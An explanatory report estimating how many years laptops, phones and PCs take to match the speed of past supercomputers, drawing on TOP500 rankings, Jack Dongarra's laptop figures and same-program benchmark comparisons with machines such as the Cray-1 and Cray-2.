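# How long it takes consumer hardware to match the speed of past supercomputers

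## What is compared, and how computer speed is measured

A supercomputer is a computer that runs far faster than nearly all others of its time. The fastest machine of one decade becomes unremarkable within the next one or two, and eventually a laptop, graphics card or phone does arithmetic just as quickly. The usual estimate is that consumer hardware takes one to two decades to catch up. The question here is whether that estimate is right, for which machines, and for what kind of speed.

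Meuer and Gietl (2012), in *Supercomputers*, quote programmers as saying that "today's supercomputer will become tomorrow's workstation". Hans Meuer, who co-founded the main ranking of supercomputers, had earlier projected the growth of supercomputers on a chart in *The TOP500 Project* (2008), a set of slides. The chart also has points for notebook computers and two labels, "6-8 years" and "8-10 years", which the slide does not explain. The shorter interval is probably the time the world's fastest machine takes to fall to 500th place, and the longer one the time a notebook then needs to match the machine in 500th place. If so, a notebook matches the world's fastest machine after 14 to 18 years, which is within the usual estimate.

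### The machines

No fixed speed defines a supercomputer, but price and size give a fair idea of what counts as one. The CDC 6600 of 1964, which many historians consider the first successful supercomputer, cost $2.37 million, or about $25 million in 2025 dollars. The Cray-2 of the mid-1980s cost roughly $22 million, according to Meuer and Gietl. LineShine, the current record holder, in Shenzhen, has 13.8 million cores (units that each run their own stream of instructions) and draws 42 megawatts.

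Consumer hardware means devices that the general public can buy at ordinary prices: laptops, desktop PCs, gaming graphics cards, consoles and phones. It excludes the accelerator chips that companies such as Nvidia and AMD make for data centres, even though a single chip is small enough to carry.

That boundary needs care because the two kinds of machine now have closely related parts. In his 2026 talk *Growing Up at Argonne National Laboratory*, Jack Dongarra, who introduced the test behind the ranking, said that 92% of the 500 ranked systems use the x86 instruction set, the one in most PCs. More than 99% of the speed of El Capitan, the fastest American machine, comes from its graphics processors, or GPUs. A GPU is a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units, a design that manufacturers first developed for games. Tom's Hardware reported that LineShine, by contrast, has no GPUs or other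 accelerators.

### FLOP and FLOP/s

Computers store numbers with a fractional part in a form much like scientific notation, called floating point. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on these numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine does per second. A total in FLOP measures the size of a job. Even a slow computer can finish a large job given enough time, so a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s.

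The prefixes go up in steps of a thousand: mega (10^6), giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15) and exa (10^18). To illustrate exa, Dongarra imagines every person on Earth doing one calculation per second. Eight billion people would need about four years to do what an exaFLOP/s machine does in one second.

A chip's *peak* speed is the speed it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. An engineer can calculate it by multiplying the number of units by the operations each can do per clock tick and by the number of ticks per second. *Measured* speed is the speed the machine reaches on an actual program. It is always lower, because units sit idle while data travel to them, but the gap varies widely between machines. LineShine reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the ranking test, and Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* gives its peak as 2.736, so it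 ran at 80% of peak. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), the organisers' summary of the June ranking, lists El Capitan with a measured speed of 1.809 exaFLOP/s and a peak of 2.821, or 64%. Aurora, in fourth place, reached 51%. El Capitan would therefore be the world's fastest computer if the ranking used peak speed. The gap has existed from the start. The CDC 6600 had a nominal speed of about 3 megaFLOP/s, but ordinary Fortran programs ran at only about 0.5.

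Manufacturers of consumer chips normally advertise peak speeds, while records for supercomputers since the 1980s mostly give measured speeds. Comparing a chip's peak speed with a supercomputer's measured speed makes the chip look faster than it is.

FLOP/s figures also depend on the *number format*, which is how many bits the chip uses for each number. The standard 64-bit format has 1 bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits, which gives about 16 decimal digits of accuracy. A 32-bit number has about 7 digits and the common 16-bit format about 3. AI chips also use 8-bit and even 4-bit numbers. Shorter numbers take less space, move faster and need smaller circuits, so the same chip can have very different speeds in different formats. In Dongarra's example, a Sony PlayStation had a peak of 205 gigaFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic and 15 in 64-bit. A lag is therefore hard to interpret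 without knowing the format.

### Linpack and the TOP500

The Linpack test determines the ranking. The machine solves a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, Ax = b, where A is a "dense" matrix of random numbers, meaning that hardly any of them are zero. It uses Gaussian elimination, which subtracts multiples of one equation from the others until the last equation has only one unknown, solves that, and works backwards to find the rest. At each stage the program also swaps rows so that it divides by the largest available number, which keeps rounding errors small.

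The number of operations this method needs is known in advance, about (2/3)*n*³ for large *n*, so nobody counts them during the run. The score is that number divided by the running time. In the data file for the June 2026 list from Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), LineShine's *n* is 37,647,359, which gives about 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP. At 2.198 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the run must have lasted about 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours.

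Meuer and Gietl explain that the Linpack rules require full 64-bit accuracy in all the arithmetic, which excludes programs that find a rough answer in a shorter format and then refine it. The rules also exclude Strassen's method and other ways of multiplying matrices with fewer operations. A cleverer algorithm therefore cannot raise a machine's score, so a lag measured on Linpack compares only hardware. If programmers have meanwhile found a way to do the same scientific job with a tenth of the arithmetic, a home computer may be able to do that job long before it matches the old machine's FLOP/s.

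Before 1993, Meuer's group at the University of Mannheim simply counted supercomputers, and found 530 of them in 1992. By then the count was no longer meaningful because it lumped small machines together with very large ones, so the group switched to a ranking. *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015) explains that they wanted measured speeds because they had seen "outlandish" estimates for machines that barely worked or did not exist. They chose Linpack because it adjusts to machines of any size and had by far the most published results. The main alternative, a set of programs closer to real scientific work, had results for no more than 40% of the systems. Linpack was never meant to represent typical scientific programs, and it can mislead about them because slow memory hardly affects the score. Strohmaier and colleagues regard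 it as a reasonable upper bound on what real programs achieve.

The result is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest computers by Linpack speed, which has appeared every June and November since 1993. It includes only machines whose owners submit a score. China stopped submitting its systems in the early 2020s, and large cloud companies mostly keep theirs off the list. The Express Tribune (2026) quoted Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California as saying that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the cloud companies' systems were included. So the No. 1 machine of recent years may not be the fastest in existence. If an unlisted machine reached a given speed earlier, the true lag for that speed is longer than the lag calculated from the list.

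The table has eight machines that held the record. The speeds from 1993 to 2008 come from TOP500's own history of its leaders.

| Machine | Date | Speed | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 3 megaFLOP/s | peak (nominal) |
| Cray-1 | 1976 | 160 megaFLOP/s | peak |
| Cray-2 | 1985 | 1.41 gigaFLOP/s | Linpack |
| CM-5 | June 1993 | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | Linpack |
| ASCI Red | June 1997 | 1.068 teraFLOP/s | Linpack |
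| Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.026 petaFLOP/s | Linpack |
| Frontier | June 2022 | 1.102 exaFLOP/s | Linpack |
| LineShine | June 2026 | 2.198 exaFLOP/s | Linpack |

LineShine still leads the latest TOP500 list, announced on November 16, and the top ten machines are the same as in June (TOP500, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) gives LineShine the same score of 2.198 exaFLOP/s.

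Each date in the table is for a particular speed, which a machine may later exceed because owners upgrade. ASCI Red, for example, had more than doubled its score, to 2.38 teraFLOP/s, by November 1999, so there are at least two answers to when a home computer caught up with it, depending on which score is used.

### The lag

The lag for a given speed is the number of years between the date the largest machine first recorded that speed and the date a consumer device reaches it. For the CM-5, which recorded 59.7 gigaFLOP/s in June 1993, the lag runs from that month until a single consumer device reaches that speed on the same measure.

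If that has already happened, the lag is an *observed* one, and only the two dates are open to dispute. For the newest machines it has not happened, and the best anyone can offer is a *projected* lag, which needs an assumption about growth. Let *a* be the years since the record, *S* the record speed, *C* the speed of the best consumer device today, and *g* the factor by which consumer speed grows each year. Then

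projected lag = *a* + log(*S*/*C*) / log(*g*).

Suppose a record is five years old and consumer devices are still a thousand times slower. They need about ten doublings in speed to match it. If consumer speed doubles every two years, that takes 20 more years, so the projected lag is 25 years. If it doubles every three years, the projected lag is 35 years. The ten-year difference comes entirely from the assumed growth rate.

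The average of observed lags tends to be too short, because recent machines can be included only if consumer hardware matched them unusually quickly. Frontier, for example, set its record in 2022, so as of December 2026 it could have an observed lag only if that lag were under five years. The more of these recent machines the average includes, the stronger this bias.

### Three choices behind any figure

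Careful estimates of the lag can differ by decades because they use different reference machines, measures of speed or consumer devices. We can roughly compare the effects of these choices by expressing each in years, again assuming that consumer speed doubles every two years, a round number used only for illustration.

The lag depends on whether the reference machine is No. 1 on the list or No. 500. In June 1993 the No. 1 machine, the CM-5, was about 140 times as fast as No. 500, which Dongarra puts at 0.42 gigaFLOP/s. At the illustrative rate, a consumer device would pass No. 500's speed some 14 years before No. 1's. In June 2026 No. 500 ran at 2.66 petaFLOP/s and LineShine, at No. 1, was more than 800 times as fast, which makes the difference about 19 years. The choice of No. 1 machine also matters, because the top speed rises in jumps. Japan's Earth Simulator took first place in 2002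 at 35.86 teraFLOP/s, almost five times the speed of the previous leader, and kept it for five lists. A machine that far ahead of its time will have a longer lag than other No. 1 machines of its period.

The measure includes both the test and the number format. Using peak speed instead of Linpack changes LineShine's figure by a quarter, equivalent to little more than half a year of progress, and Aurora's by nearly a factor of two, or about two years. The number format can matter much more. Switching from 64-bit to 32-bit arithmetic raises the speed of Dongarra's PlayStation by a factor of almost 14, or seven to eight years of progress. Changing the measure for both machines in a comparison may cancel out some of this effect, but changing it for only one does not, as when a new chip's 16-bit peak is compared with an old machine's 64-bit Linpack score.

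Finally, the lag depends on which consumer device is chosen and which date is used for it. Phones, thin laptops and large gaming graphics cards are all consumer hardware, but the most expensive may cost ten times as much as the cheapest and draw far more power. If a gaming card is ten times as fast as a laptop of the same year, the laptop's lag is between six and seven years longer. The date matters because a new device may first go on sale at a price few people will pay and take several more years to become common. The comparison must also use a single device, because a hobbyist could wire together enough consoles to match an old record on almost any date, at a cost that has little to do with ordinary prices.

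## Evidence from the ranking lists: laptops against the TOP500

The compilers of the TOP500 publish a chart showing the speeds of the No. 1 and No. 500 machines over the list's history. For more than twenty years they have used laptops to give audiences a sense of its scale. *Biannual Top-500 Computer Lists Track Changing Environments For Scientific Computing* (Dongarra, Meuer and colleagues, 2001) remarked that many laptops of the day would have been on the 1993 list. *Five Trends*, a set of slides on the June 2002 list, has a point on the chart labelled "My Laptop". Jack Dongarra also plots his laptops in his own talks, usually with their speeds, so his slides compare them with the world's largest computers over fifteen years.

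### Dongarra's readings

The earliest figures are from July 2011, when Dongarra (2011) put his laptop at 6 gigaFLOP/s and his iPad 2 at 0.62 gigaFLOP/s. *A Look at High Performance Computing* (2015) and *An Overview of High Performance Computing and Benchmark Changes for the Future* (2016) both give 70 gigaFLOP/s for the laptop. *An Overview of High Performance Computing and Future Requirements* (2019), *HPC* (2020) and *HPC* (2021) all give 166 gigaFLOP/s. In August 2026, Dongarra gave 426 gigaFLOP/s.

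| Date of talk | Laptop (gigaFLOP/s) | Phone or tablet (gigaFLOP/s) | No. 500 (teraFLOP/s) | No. 1 (petaFLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2011 | 6 | 0.62 (iPad 2) | 41 | 8.2 |
| October 2015 | 70 | 4 (iPhone) | 166 | 33.9 |
| December 2016 | 70 | 4 (iPhone and iPad) | 349 | 93 |
| September 2019 | 166 | none | 1,020 | 148 |
| September 2020 | 166 | none | 1,230 | 415 |
| September 2021 | 166 | none | 1,520 | 442 |
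| August 2026 | 426 | none | 2,660 | 2,198 |

### Lags against the No. 1 machines

The lag for each reading is the number of years between the talk and the most recent list whose No. 1 machine the laptop beats. This is an upper limit, because Dongarra may have owned the laptop for some time before the talk, and shops may have sold an equally fast one even earlier.

The 2011 laptop speed of 6 gigaFLOP/s is slower than every No. 1 machine in the TOP500's history. Even the first, the CM-5, was ten times as fast. The laptop speed does exceed the Cray-2's 1985 score of 1.41 gigaFLOP/s, so laptops took at most 26 years to match that score.

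The October 2015 laptop figure of 70 gigaFLOP/s exceeds the 59.7 gigaFLOP/s that TOP500 lists for Los Alamos's 1,024-processor CM-5 in June 1993, so the lag is at most 22 years and four months. Meuer and Gietl put a "powerful notebook" at 70 gigaFLOP/s at the beginning of 2012, which shortens the lag to about 18.5 years. They add that notebooks had become six times as fast in four years, or about 57% faster each year. At that rate, a notebook would have passed the CM-5 about four months earlier, in the second half of 2011, and the lag would be a little over 18 years.

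Strohmaier and colleagues list the speed of the top-ranked supercomputer each November. Japan's Numerical Wind Tunnel led in November 1993 with 124.5 gigaFLOP/s. Dongarra's laptop result from September 2019, nearly 26 years later, is faster at 166 gigaFLOP/s. It is less than 3% below the 170.4 gigaFLOP/s that the Numerical Wind Tunnel had reached by November 1994.

The August 2026 laptop, at 426 gigaFLOP/s, is faster than CP-PACS, a Japanese machine that led the TOP500 in November 1996 with 368.2. The lag for CP-PACS is therefore at most 29 years and nine months. ASCI Red, which took the lead in June 1997, ran at 1,068 gigaFLOP/s, two and a half times the laptop's speed. Its record was already 29 years old at the time of the talk, so the lag for Dongarra's laptops to match it will be longer than 29 years.

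Between 2019 and 2026, the laptop's speed doubled about every five years. If that continues, it will match ASCI Red's score around 2033, a lag of about 36 years. If its speed doubled every two years instead, it would match that score in 2029, a lag of about 32 years. Meuer and Gietl had expected a notebook to reach one teraFLOP/s in 2015, 18 years after ASCI Red, but Dongarra's laptop that year had 7% of that speed.

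Phones and tablets are further behind. At 4 gigaFLOP/s in 2015, the iPhone was faster than the Cray-2 but far slower than the CM-5, so phones took at most 30 years to match the Cray-2. Meuer and Gietl give the iPad 2 two-thirds of the Cray-2's performance, but Dongarra's figure of 0.62 gigaFLOP/s is only 44% of the Cray-2's Linpack score. Neither source explains the difference, which shows how loosely people quote such figures.

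### Lags against No. 500

The speed of the last machine on the list, No. 500, rises far more smoothly than that of the first, so it is a better basis for comparison. It was 0.42 gigaFLOP/s in June 1993. According to HPCwire's *A Decade and a Half of the TOP500* (2008), every machine on the list had reached one teraFLOP/s by June 2005. If growth was steady between those dates, the speed increased by a factor of 1.91 a year, the same rate that Strohmaier and colleagues fitted to the list up to 2008. That rate gives an estimate of when No. 500 matched each laptop's speed. The table uses Meuer and Gietl's date for the 70 gigaFLOP/s figure because it is the earlier one.

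| Laptop reading | No. 500 had this speed in | Lag, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 gigaFLOP/s, July 2011 | mid-1997 | 14 years |
| 70 gigaFLOP/s, early 2012 | spring 2001 | 11 years |
| 166 gigaFLOP/s, September 2019 | autumn 2002 | 17 years |
| 426 gigaFLOP/s, August 2026 | early 2004 | 22 to 23 years |

If, as Dongarra and colleagues remarked, many laptops of 2001 would have made the 1993 list, the lag against No. 500 was then about eight years. Apart from the odd reading of July 2011, the lag has grown every time, from about eight years to eleven, seventeen and then more than twenty. The iPad 2 would have made the first list, 18 years before Dongarra's 2011 talk, and the iPhone of 2015 matched the No. 500 of about the end of 1996, 19 years earlier.

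Laptops have fallen further behind TOP500 machines of the same date. In June 2012, No. 500 ran at 60.8 teraFLOP/s, about 870 times the speed of Meuer and Gietl's notebook. No. 500 was about 6,100 times as fast as Dongarra's laptop in 2019 and about 6,200 times as fast in 2026, so the gap widened sevenfold and then barely changed. The gap to No. 1 kept growing. That machine was about 230,000 times as fast as the notebook in 2012, about 900,000 times as fast as the laptop in 2019, and more than 5 million times as fast in 2026.

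### From No. 1 to No. 500

According to Meuer and Gietl, a system usually takes six to eight years to fall from No. 1 to No. 500, and a notebook matches its performance eight to ten years after that. This confirms the likely meaning of the two labels on Meuer's chart. Dongarra's charts of 2011 and 2016 also carry the label "6-8 years". Readers can check these intervals for individual machines in the historical lists.

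| No. 1 machine | Speed | Date of record | No. 500 reached it | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CM-5 | 59.7 gigaFLOP/s | June 1993 | about early 2001 | 7 to 8 |
| ASCI Red | 1.07 teraFLOP/s | June 1997 | June 2005 | 8 |
| Earth Simulator | 35.9 teraFLOP/s | June 2002 | by June 2011 | at most 9 |
| Roadrunner | 1.03 petaFLOP/s | June 2008 | second half of 2019 | over 11 |
| Tianhe-1A | 2.57 petaFLOP/s | November 2010 | between 2021 and June 2026 | 11 to 16 |
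| K computer | 8.16 petaFLOP/s | June 2011 | not by June 2026 | over 15 |

The rule was accurate for the 1990s. In 1997, when ASCI Red was the only teraFLOP/s machine on the list, Meuer used the rule to publicly predict that in eight years no machine on the list would be slower than one teraFLOP/s. He was right.

It has since failed. TOP500's *June 2008* (2008) introduced IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos as the first supercomputer to reach a petaFLOP/s. Early that year, Meuer had projected that the whole list would reach that speed by June 2016. It took until June 2019, when the entry level of 1.02 petaFLOP/s was still slightly below Roadrunner's 1.026. When Dongarra showed the "6-8 years" label in December 2016, Roadrunner's record was eight and a half years old and the No. 500 machine was a third as fast. The K computer is a clearer case, because fifteen years after it took first place, the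 last machine on the list is only a third as fast as K was then.

Part of the reason is that owners replace their machines less often. Strohmaier and colleagues found that until 2012 about 190 of the 500 systems dropped off the list every six months. In June 2020 only 51 did, which Dongarra called a record low. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 100 new systems a year since 2020. In *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018), Strohmaier estimated that owners were using systems about twice as long as before growth slowed in 2013. He also noted that the gap between the largest machines and the rest had widened. Missing entries may also contribute, because every fast machine that stays off the list leaves room for a slower one at the bottom. The true 500th-fastest computer is therefore faster than the one on the list, but nobody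 knows by how much.

It would be natural to blame the slower fall to No. 500 for the longer lags on Dongarra's laptops, but the dates rule this out. A No. 1 machine's lag consists of the time until No. 500 matches it plus the time until a laptop does:

| No. 1 machine | Until No. 500 matched it | From then until the laptop reading | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CM-5 (June 1993) | 7.7 years | 10.9 years | 18.6 years |
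| Numerical Wind Tunnel (November 1993) | 8.4 years | 17.5 years | 25.9 years |
| CP-PACS (November 1996) | 7.0 years | 22.7 years | 29.7 years |

All three machines fell to No. 500 within a few months of schedule. The whole increase came afterwards, because laptops took longer to match the speed of No. 500. The slower fall down the list affects only the machines of the past two decades, and no laptop in this series has come near their speeds. Roadrunner's speed took 11 years to become entry-level on the list, compared with seven or eight for its predecessors of the 1990s. Unless laptops start improving faster, they will take longer to match Roadrunner than they took to match any machine in the table.

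### How far to trust the laptop figures

Dongarra used his laptop as an illustration in a talk and never presented it as data. The series follows one person's purchases, and he evidently did not update the number each time, since the 166 appears in three successive years. The 70 may be older than it looks, because Meuer, his fellow compiler, and Gietl, a colleague, gave the same figure for the beginning of 2012. If it is the same estimate, Dongarra was still using it almost five years later, and it does not count as a second piece of evidence.

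The slides also don't describe the test. The numbers look more like peak speeds than Linpack scores, although the point sits on a chart of Linpack scores. Dongarra's 2015 slides list the number of 64-bit operations an Intel core can do per clock cycle as 8 for the server chips of 2011 and 16 for those of 2013. Laptop chips of the same generations have closely related cores. Four cores at 8 operations per cycle and 2.2 gigahertz have a peak of 70.4 gigaFLOP/s, and four at 16 operations per cycle and 2.6 gigahertz have a peak of 166.4 gigaFLOP/s. Both results match the slides almost exactly. This could be a coincidence, since many combinations of cores and clock speeds are possible, but two matches with such ordinary chips make it fairly likely that the figures are peaks.

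If they are, the laptops were slower on Linpack than the chart suggests, and some of the comparisons with No. 1 machines are in doubt. The 2015 laptop would have to run at 85% of its peak speed to beat the CM-5, and the 2026 laptop at 86% to beat CP-PACS. Those percentages are high, since the ten fastest supercomputers of June 2026 reach between 51% and 82%. The 2019 laptop needs only 75% to beat the Numerical Wind Tunnel. The comparison with No. 500 hardly changes, because No. 500 was getting faster so quickly in those years that a laptop 20% slower would match the No. 500 of only about four months earlier.

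The same arithmetic shows an error in the opposite direction, which overstates the lag. If chips could do 16 operations per cycle from 2013, a laptop with a peak of 166 gigaFLOP/s could have been on sale about six years before it appeared in Dongarra's talk. The lag for the Numerical Wind Tunnel would then be about 20 years instead of nearly 26. The 2026 reading has the same weakness, because Dongarra's laptop need not have been among the fastest on the market. A laptop with 16 cores, each doing 16 operations per cycle at 4.2 gigahertz, would have a peak of 1,075 gigaFLOP/s, which is well above the figure for Dongarra's laptop and just above ASCI Red's score.

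The 2011 figure is best left out, because a laptop at 6 gigaFLOP/s in July and a notebook at 70 gigaFLOP/s the following winter cannot both be typical of their time. A single core that does 2 operations per cycle at 3 gigahertz peaks at exactly 6 gigaFLOP/s, so Dongarra may have counted one core of an old machine or run a test that used only one. Including the figure would make laptops appear to have improved 71-fold in fifteen years, whereas the gain from the notebook of early 2012 to the laptop of 2026 is only sixfold.

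Finally, the series leaves out graphics cards, which many home computers have. In the same 2011 talk, Dongarra described a graphics processor with a 64-bit peak of 78 gigaFLOP/s, thirteen times his laptop's figure and above the CM-5's score.

There are few other dated results to check the series against. Meuer and Gietl's notebook is the most useful, because they give both a date and a growth rate. Working backwards from their sixfold gain gives about 12 gigaFLOP/s for a powerful notebook in early 2008, twice the speed Dongarra reported for his own notebook three years later. No. 500 had that speed around the middle of 1998, so the lag against No. 500 in early 2008 was between nine and ten years. This falls between the eight years of 2001 and the eleven of 2012. It also agrees with the rule of eight to ten years, which is expected because the rule comes from the same people.

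### Whether one to two decades fits

A lag of one to two decades behind the TOP500's No. 500 system fits the period from about 2008 to 2019, when laptops went from just under ten years behind to at most 17. The lag was shorter before that. By 2026 Dongarra's laptop was 22 or 23 years behind, though a faster laptop could cut that to around 20.

For the No. 1 machines, the usual estimate fits only the start of the series. A laptop matched the CM-5 after 18 to 20 years. The higher figure applies if the 70 gigaFLOP/s was a peak and matching the CM-5 took the chips of 2013. The lag was 20 to 26 years for the leader of late 1993 and could be as long as 30 for CP-PACS. The uncertainty is large because the 2019 and 2026 readings are far apart, and a better choice of laptop would shorten both lags. Even so, the usual estimate seems to have come from people looking at these charts around 2010, when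 it was correct. For an ordinary laptop processor doing 64-bit arithmetic today, the evidence better supports a lag of 20 to 30 years behind the former No. 1.

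## Tests that run the same program on old and new machines

Readers can't be sure what Dongarra's laptop figures measure. A comparison is easier to trust if both machines ran the same program. Usually, someone tested the supercomputer while it was in service and recorded the score, and a PC owner ran the program again decades later.

### The Cray-1 against home computers

Roy Longbottom has the longest series of such tests. He ran acceptance trials of large computers for the British government, including the country's first Cray-1s in 1979, and went on testing PCs and phones after he retired. His *Cray 1 Supercomputer Performance Comparisons With Home Computers Phones and Tablets* uses three old programs. The Livermore loops are 24 short calculations from the work of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, and the score is the geometric mean of their speeds. The version of Linpack used here solves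 only 100 equations. Whetstone, from 1972, is a mix of simple steps typical of 1960s programs. All scores below are in megaFLOP/s for a single core.

| Computer | Year | Livermore loops | Linpack | Whetstone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cray-1 | 1978 | 11.9 | 27 | 6 |
| 80486 PC, 66 MHz | 1992 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| Pentium PC, 100 MHz | 1994 | 12 | 12 | 16 |
| Pentium Pro PC, 200 MHz | 1995 | 34 | 49 | 41 |
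| Raspberry Pi | 2012 | 55 | 42 | 94 |
| Mid-priced Android phone | 2021 | 1,468 | 1,986 | 905 |
| Core i5 laptop | 2021 | 1,387 | 3,541 | 802 |

The Cray-1 was the world's fastest computer from 1976 to 1982, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Cray-1 Supercomputer*. Counting from 1976, a PC matched it after 18 years on the Livermore loops and Whetstone, and after 19 on Linpack. The choice of program hardly matters because PCs were improving so quickly. The Livermore score rose almost thirteenfold between the 80486 and the Pentium Pro, which means it doubled in less than a year.

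The choice of test matters much more for how far ahead later machines are. The 2021 laptop runs the Livermore loops 117 times as fast as the Cray-1 with an ordinary build of the program, and 359 times as fast with a build that uses the chip's widest vector instructions (which do the same operation on several numbers at once). Longbottom wrote another program that does a great deal of arithmetic on each number and keeps all the cores busy. On that program, the laptop is 1,317 times as fast in 64-bit arithmetic as Longbottom's estimate for the Cray-1. If speed doubles every two years, the difference between 117 and 1,317 is equivalent to about seven years of progress.

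The time consumer hardware takes to match a supercomputer also depends on its price. The Raspberry Pi, a small bare-board computer, cost about $70 with its case and power supply, while the Cray-1 cost $7 million. The Pi was 4.6 times as fast as the Cray-1 on the Livermore loops and 1.6 times as fast on Linpack. A computer that cheap therefore took up to 36 years to match the Cray-1, twice as long as a desktop PC.

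The Pi also helps check a popular comparison. *Fast (past) evolution*, an online account of how computers have developed, compares the first iPhone, from 2007, with the Cray-1A that the European weather centre used in 1977. On paper, the phone does 412 megaFLOP/s and the Cray 160 to 250. Nobody ran the same program on both, but the first Pi had the same type of processor core as that iPhone, running at 700 MHz instead of 412. Scaling Longbottom's Pi results by clock speed gives the phone about 32 megaFLOP/s on the Livermore loops, nearly three times the Cray-1's speed, and 25 on Linpack, slightly below the Cray-1's. A lag of about 31 years for phones therefore looks fair.

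### The effect of compilers and problem size

For decades Dongarra kept a table of Linpack results for everything from home PCs to supercomputers. The November 2001 edition, *Performance of Various Computers Using Standard Linear Equations Software* (Dongarra, 2001), gives up to three speeds for each machine. The first is for solving 100 equations, and the rules allow no changes to the program, "not even changes in the comments". The second is for solving 1,000 equations, and users may rewrite the solver as long as the answer is as accurate as the standard method's. The third is the machine's peak speed.

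Dongarra's table has two entries for the Cray-1S, a version of the Cray-1, solving 100 equations. It reached 12 megaFLOP/s in a 1983 run and 27 on the same hardware with a later compiler, the software that translates a program into the chip's own instructions. MathWorks' *The LINPACK Benchmark* gives 14 for a Cray-1 in 1977. A 100 MHz Pentium also scores 12 in Dongarra's table, matching the Cray's 1983 result. Matching the result from the later compiler took a Pentium Pro. The table lists three PCs with 200 MHz Pentium Pros, which score 38, 40 and 62, and different compilers probably explain much of the spread.

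Problem size has a larger effect, as the Cray-2 illustrates:

| Computer | 100 equations | 1,000 equations | Peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cray-2, four processors | 62 | 1,226 | 1,951 |
| Pentium Pro PC, 200 MHz (best result) | 62 | none | 200 |
| Pentium 4 PC, 1.5 GHz (best result) | 675 | 955 | 1,500 |
| Xeon, 2 GHz | 969 | 1,648 | 2,000 |

Solving 100 equations takes about 700,000 FLOP, which the Cray-2 could do in a third of a millisecond at peak speed. That is too little work to keep its four processors busy, and the machine reached 3% of its peak. A good PC of 1995 was just as fast on this problem, a lag of ten years. With 1,000 equations, the Cray-2 ran twenty times as fast as it did with 100, and PCs did not catch up until about 2001, a lag of about 16 years. The Xeon is a workstation chip, but Intel sold close relatives of it for home PCs.

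Both are far shorter than the 26 years that Dongarra's 2011 laptop reading implied for the Cray-2, which is another reason to ignore that reading. The usual Cray-2 figure of 1.41 gigaFLOP/s may not belong to the 1985 machine, because the same table lists 1,406 megaFLOP/s for a four-processor Cray-2S, a variant. The Xeon is faster than that figure, whichever machine it belongs to.

### An iPad 2 and the Cray-2

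In 2011 Dongarra's group tried Linpack on Apple's iPad 2. insideHPC's *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2* (2011) reported that the researchers had so far used only one of the tablet's two cores, and that Dongarra expected 1.5 to 1.65 gigaFLOP/s once the work was finished. The University of Tennessee's *Small and Powerful* said that the tablet would match a four-processor Cray-2, and that the fastest computer of 1985 had eight processors. Dongarra's estimate exceeds the four-processor score of 1.226 gigaFLOP/s but falls short of the 2.171 gigaFLOP/s in his table for an eight-processor Cray-2S.

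Dongarra and Luszczek (2012) describe how much work the program took in *Anatomy of a Globally Recursive Embedded LINPACK Benchmark*. Apple's mathematics library did not work on the device, and the usual free replacement was not available for it. Apple also disclosed little about the chip, so the researchers measured the sizes of its internal memories by timing long chains of memory accesses. They then wrote a Python tool that produced machine instructions directly, because compilers could not find the best way to divide the matrix into blocks. The solver is recursive. It factors the left part of the matrix, updates the right part and then factors the right part the same way, with both cores following the same steps.

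The tablet and the Cray-2 solved the same kind of problem with different programs, each tuned to its machine. The comparison is fair because Dongarra's rules for 1,000 equations allow such tuning. But a tablet owner using an ordinary compiler would have seen a much lower speed.

It is unclear whether the iPad 2 ever reached its predicted speed. Dongarra and Luszczek list 2 gigaFLOP/s for its type of processor, which is probably a peak speed, since the figures beside it for graphics chips are peaks. The iPad 2 would then have to run at 75% to 83% of its peak to match the prediction. The 0.62 gigaFLOP/s on Dongarra's July 2011 slides would be a plausible result for one core. Tablets took 26 years to match a four-processor Cray-2 if the prediction was right, and longer if 0.62 gigaFLOP/s was the best both cores could do together.

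### A university machine against a laptop

*Fast (past) evolution* compares a thin MacBook Air from 2014 with KU Leuven's IBM SP2 of 1994, which it describes as probably the fastest supercomputer in Belgium. The SP2 is a more typical supercomputer than the record holders. It entered the TOP500 at No. 198 in November 1994 and had dropped to No. 409 a year later.

| | IBM SP2, 1994 | MacBook Air, 2014 | Kind of figure |
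| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed (gigaFLOP/s, 64-bit) | 4.25 | 41.6 | peak, from specifications |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 3 | 8 | specification |
| Storage (gigabytes) | 80 | 256 | specification |
| Weight (kilograms) | 1,000 | under 2 | SP2 estimated |
| Power (watts) | over 10,000 | 45 | SP2 estimated |
| Cost (euros) | about 1 million | 1,300 | estimate |

No program ran on both the laptop and the SP2. The laptop's figure of 41.6 billion operations per second is exactly its theoretical peak (two cores times 16 operations per clock cycle times 1.3 gigahertz), and 16 processors of the SP2's type have a combined peak of about 4.2 billion, so the comparison is at least consistent in using peaks for both. In Dongarra's table, a single processor of that type reaches 89% of its peak when solving 1,000 equations, so the SP2's figure does not greatly overstate its speed.

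The laptop is almost ten times as fast as the SP2, so the lag was shorter than the twenty years between the two machines. At Meuer and Gietl's growth rate, a powerful notebook of early 2008 would have run at about 12 gigaFLOP/s, nearly three times the SP2's speed. The lag was therefore at most 13 or 14 years, in line with the shorter lags for machines well below No. 1.

### What a shared program leaves out

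Running the same program on both machines keeps the type of work and the method of counting operations constant, and it gives measured speeds instead of advertised peaks. Longbottom also compiles the Livermore loops and Linpack with 64-bit numbers to match the Cray's. The programs in his series are only loosely the same, however, because the PC versions of the Livermore loops are translations from Fortran into C.

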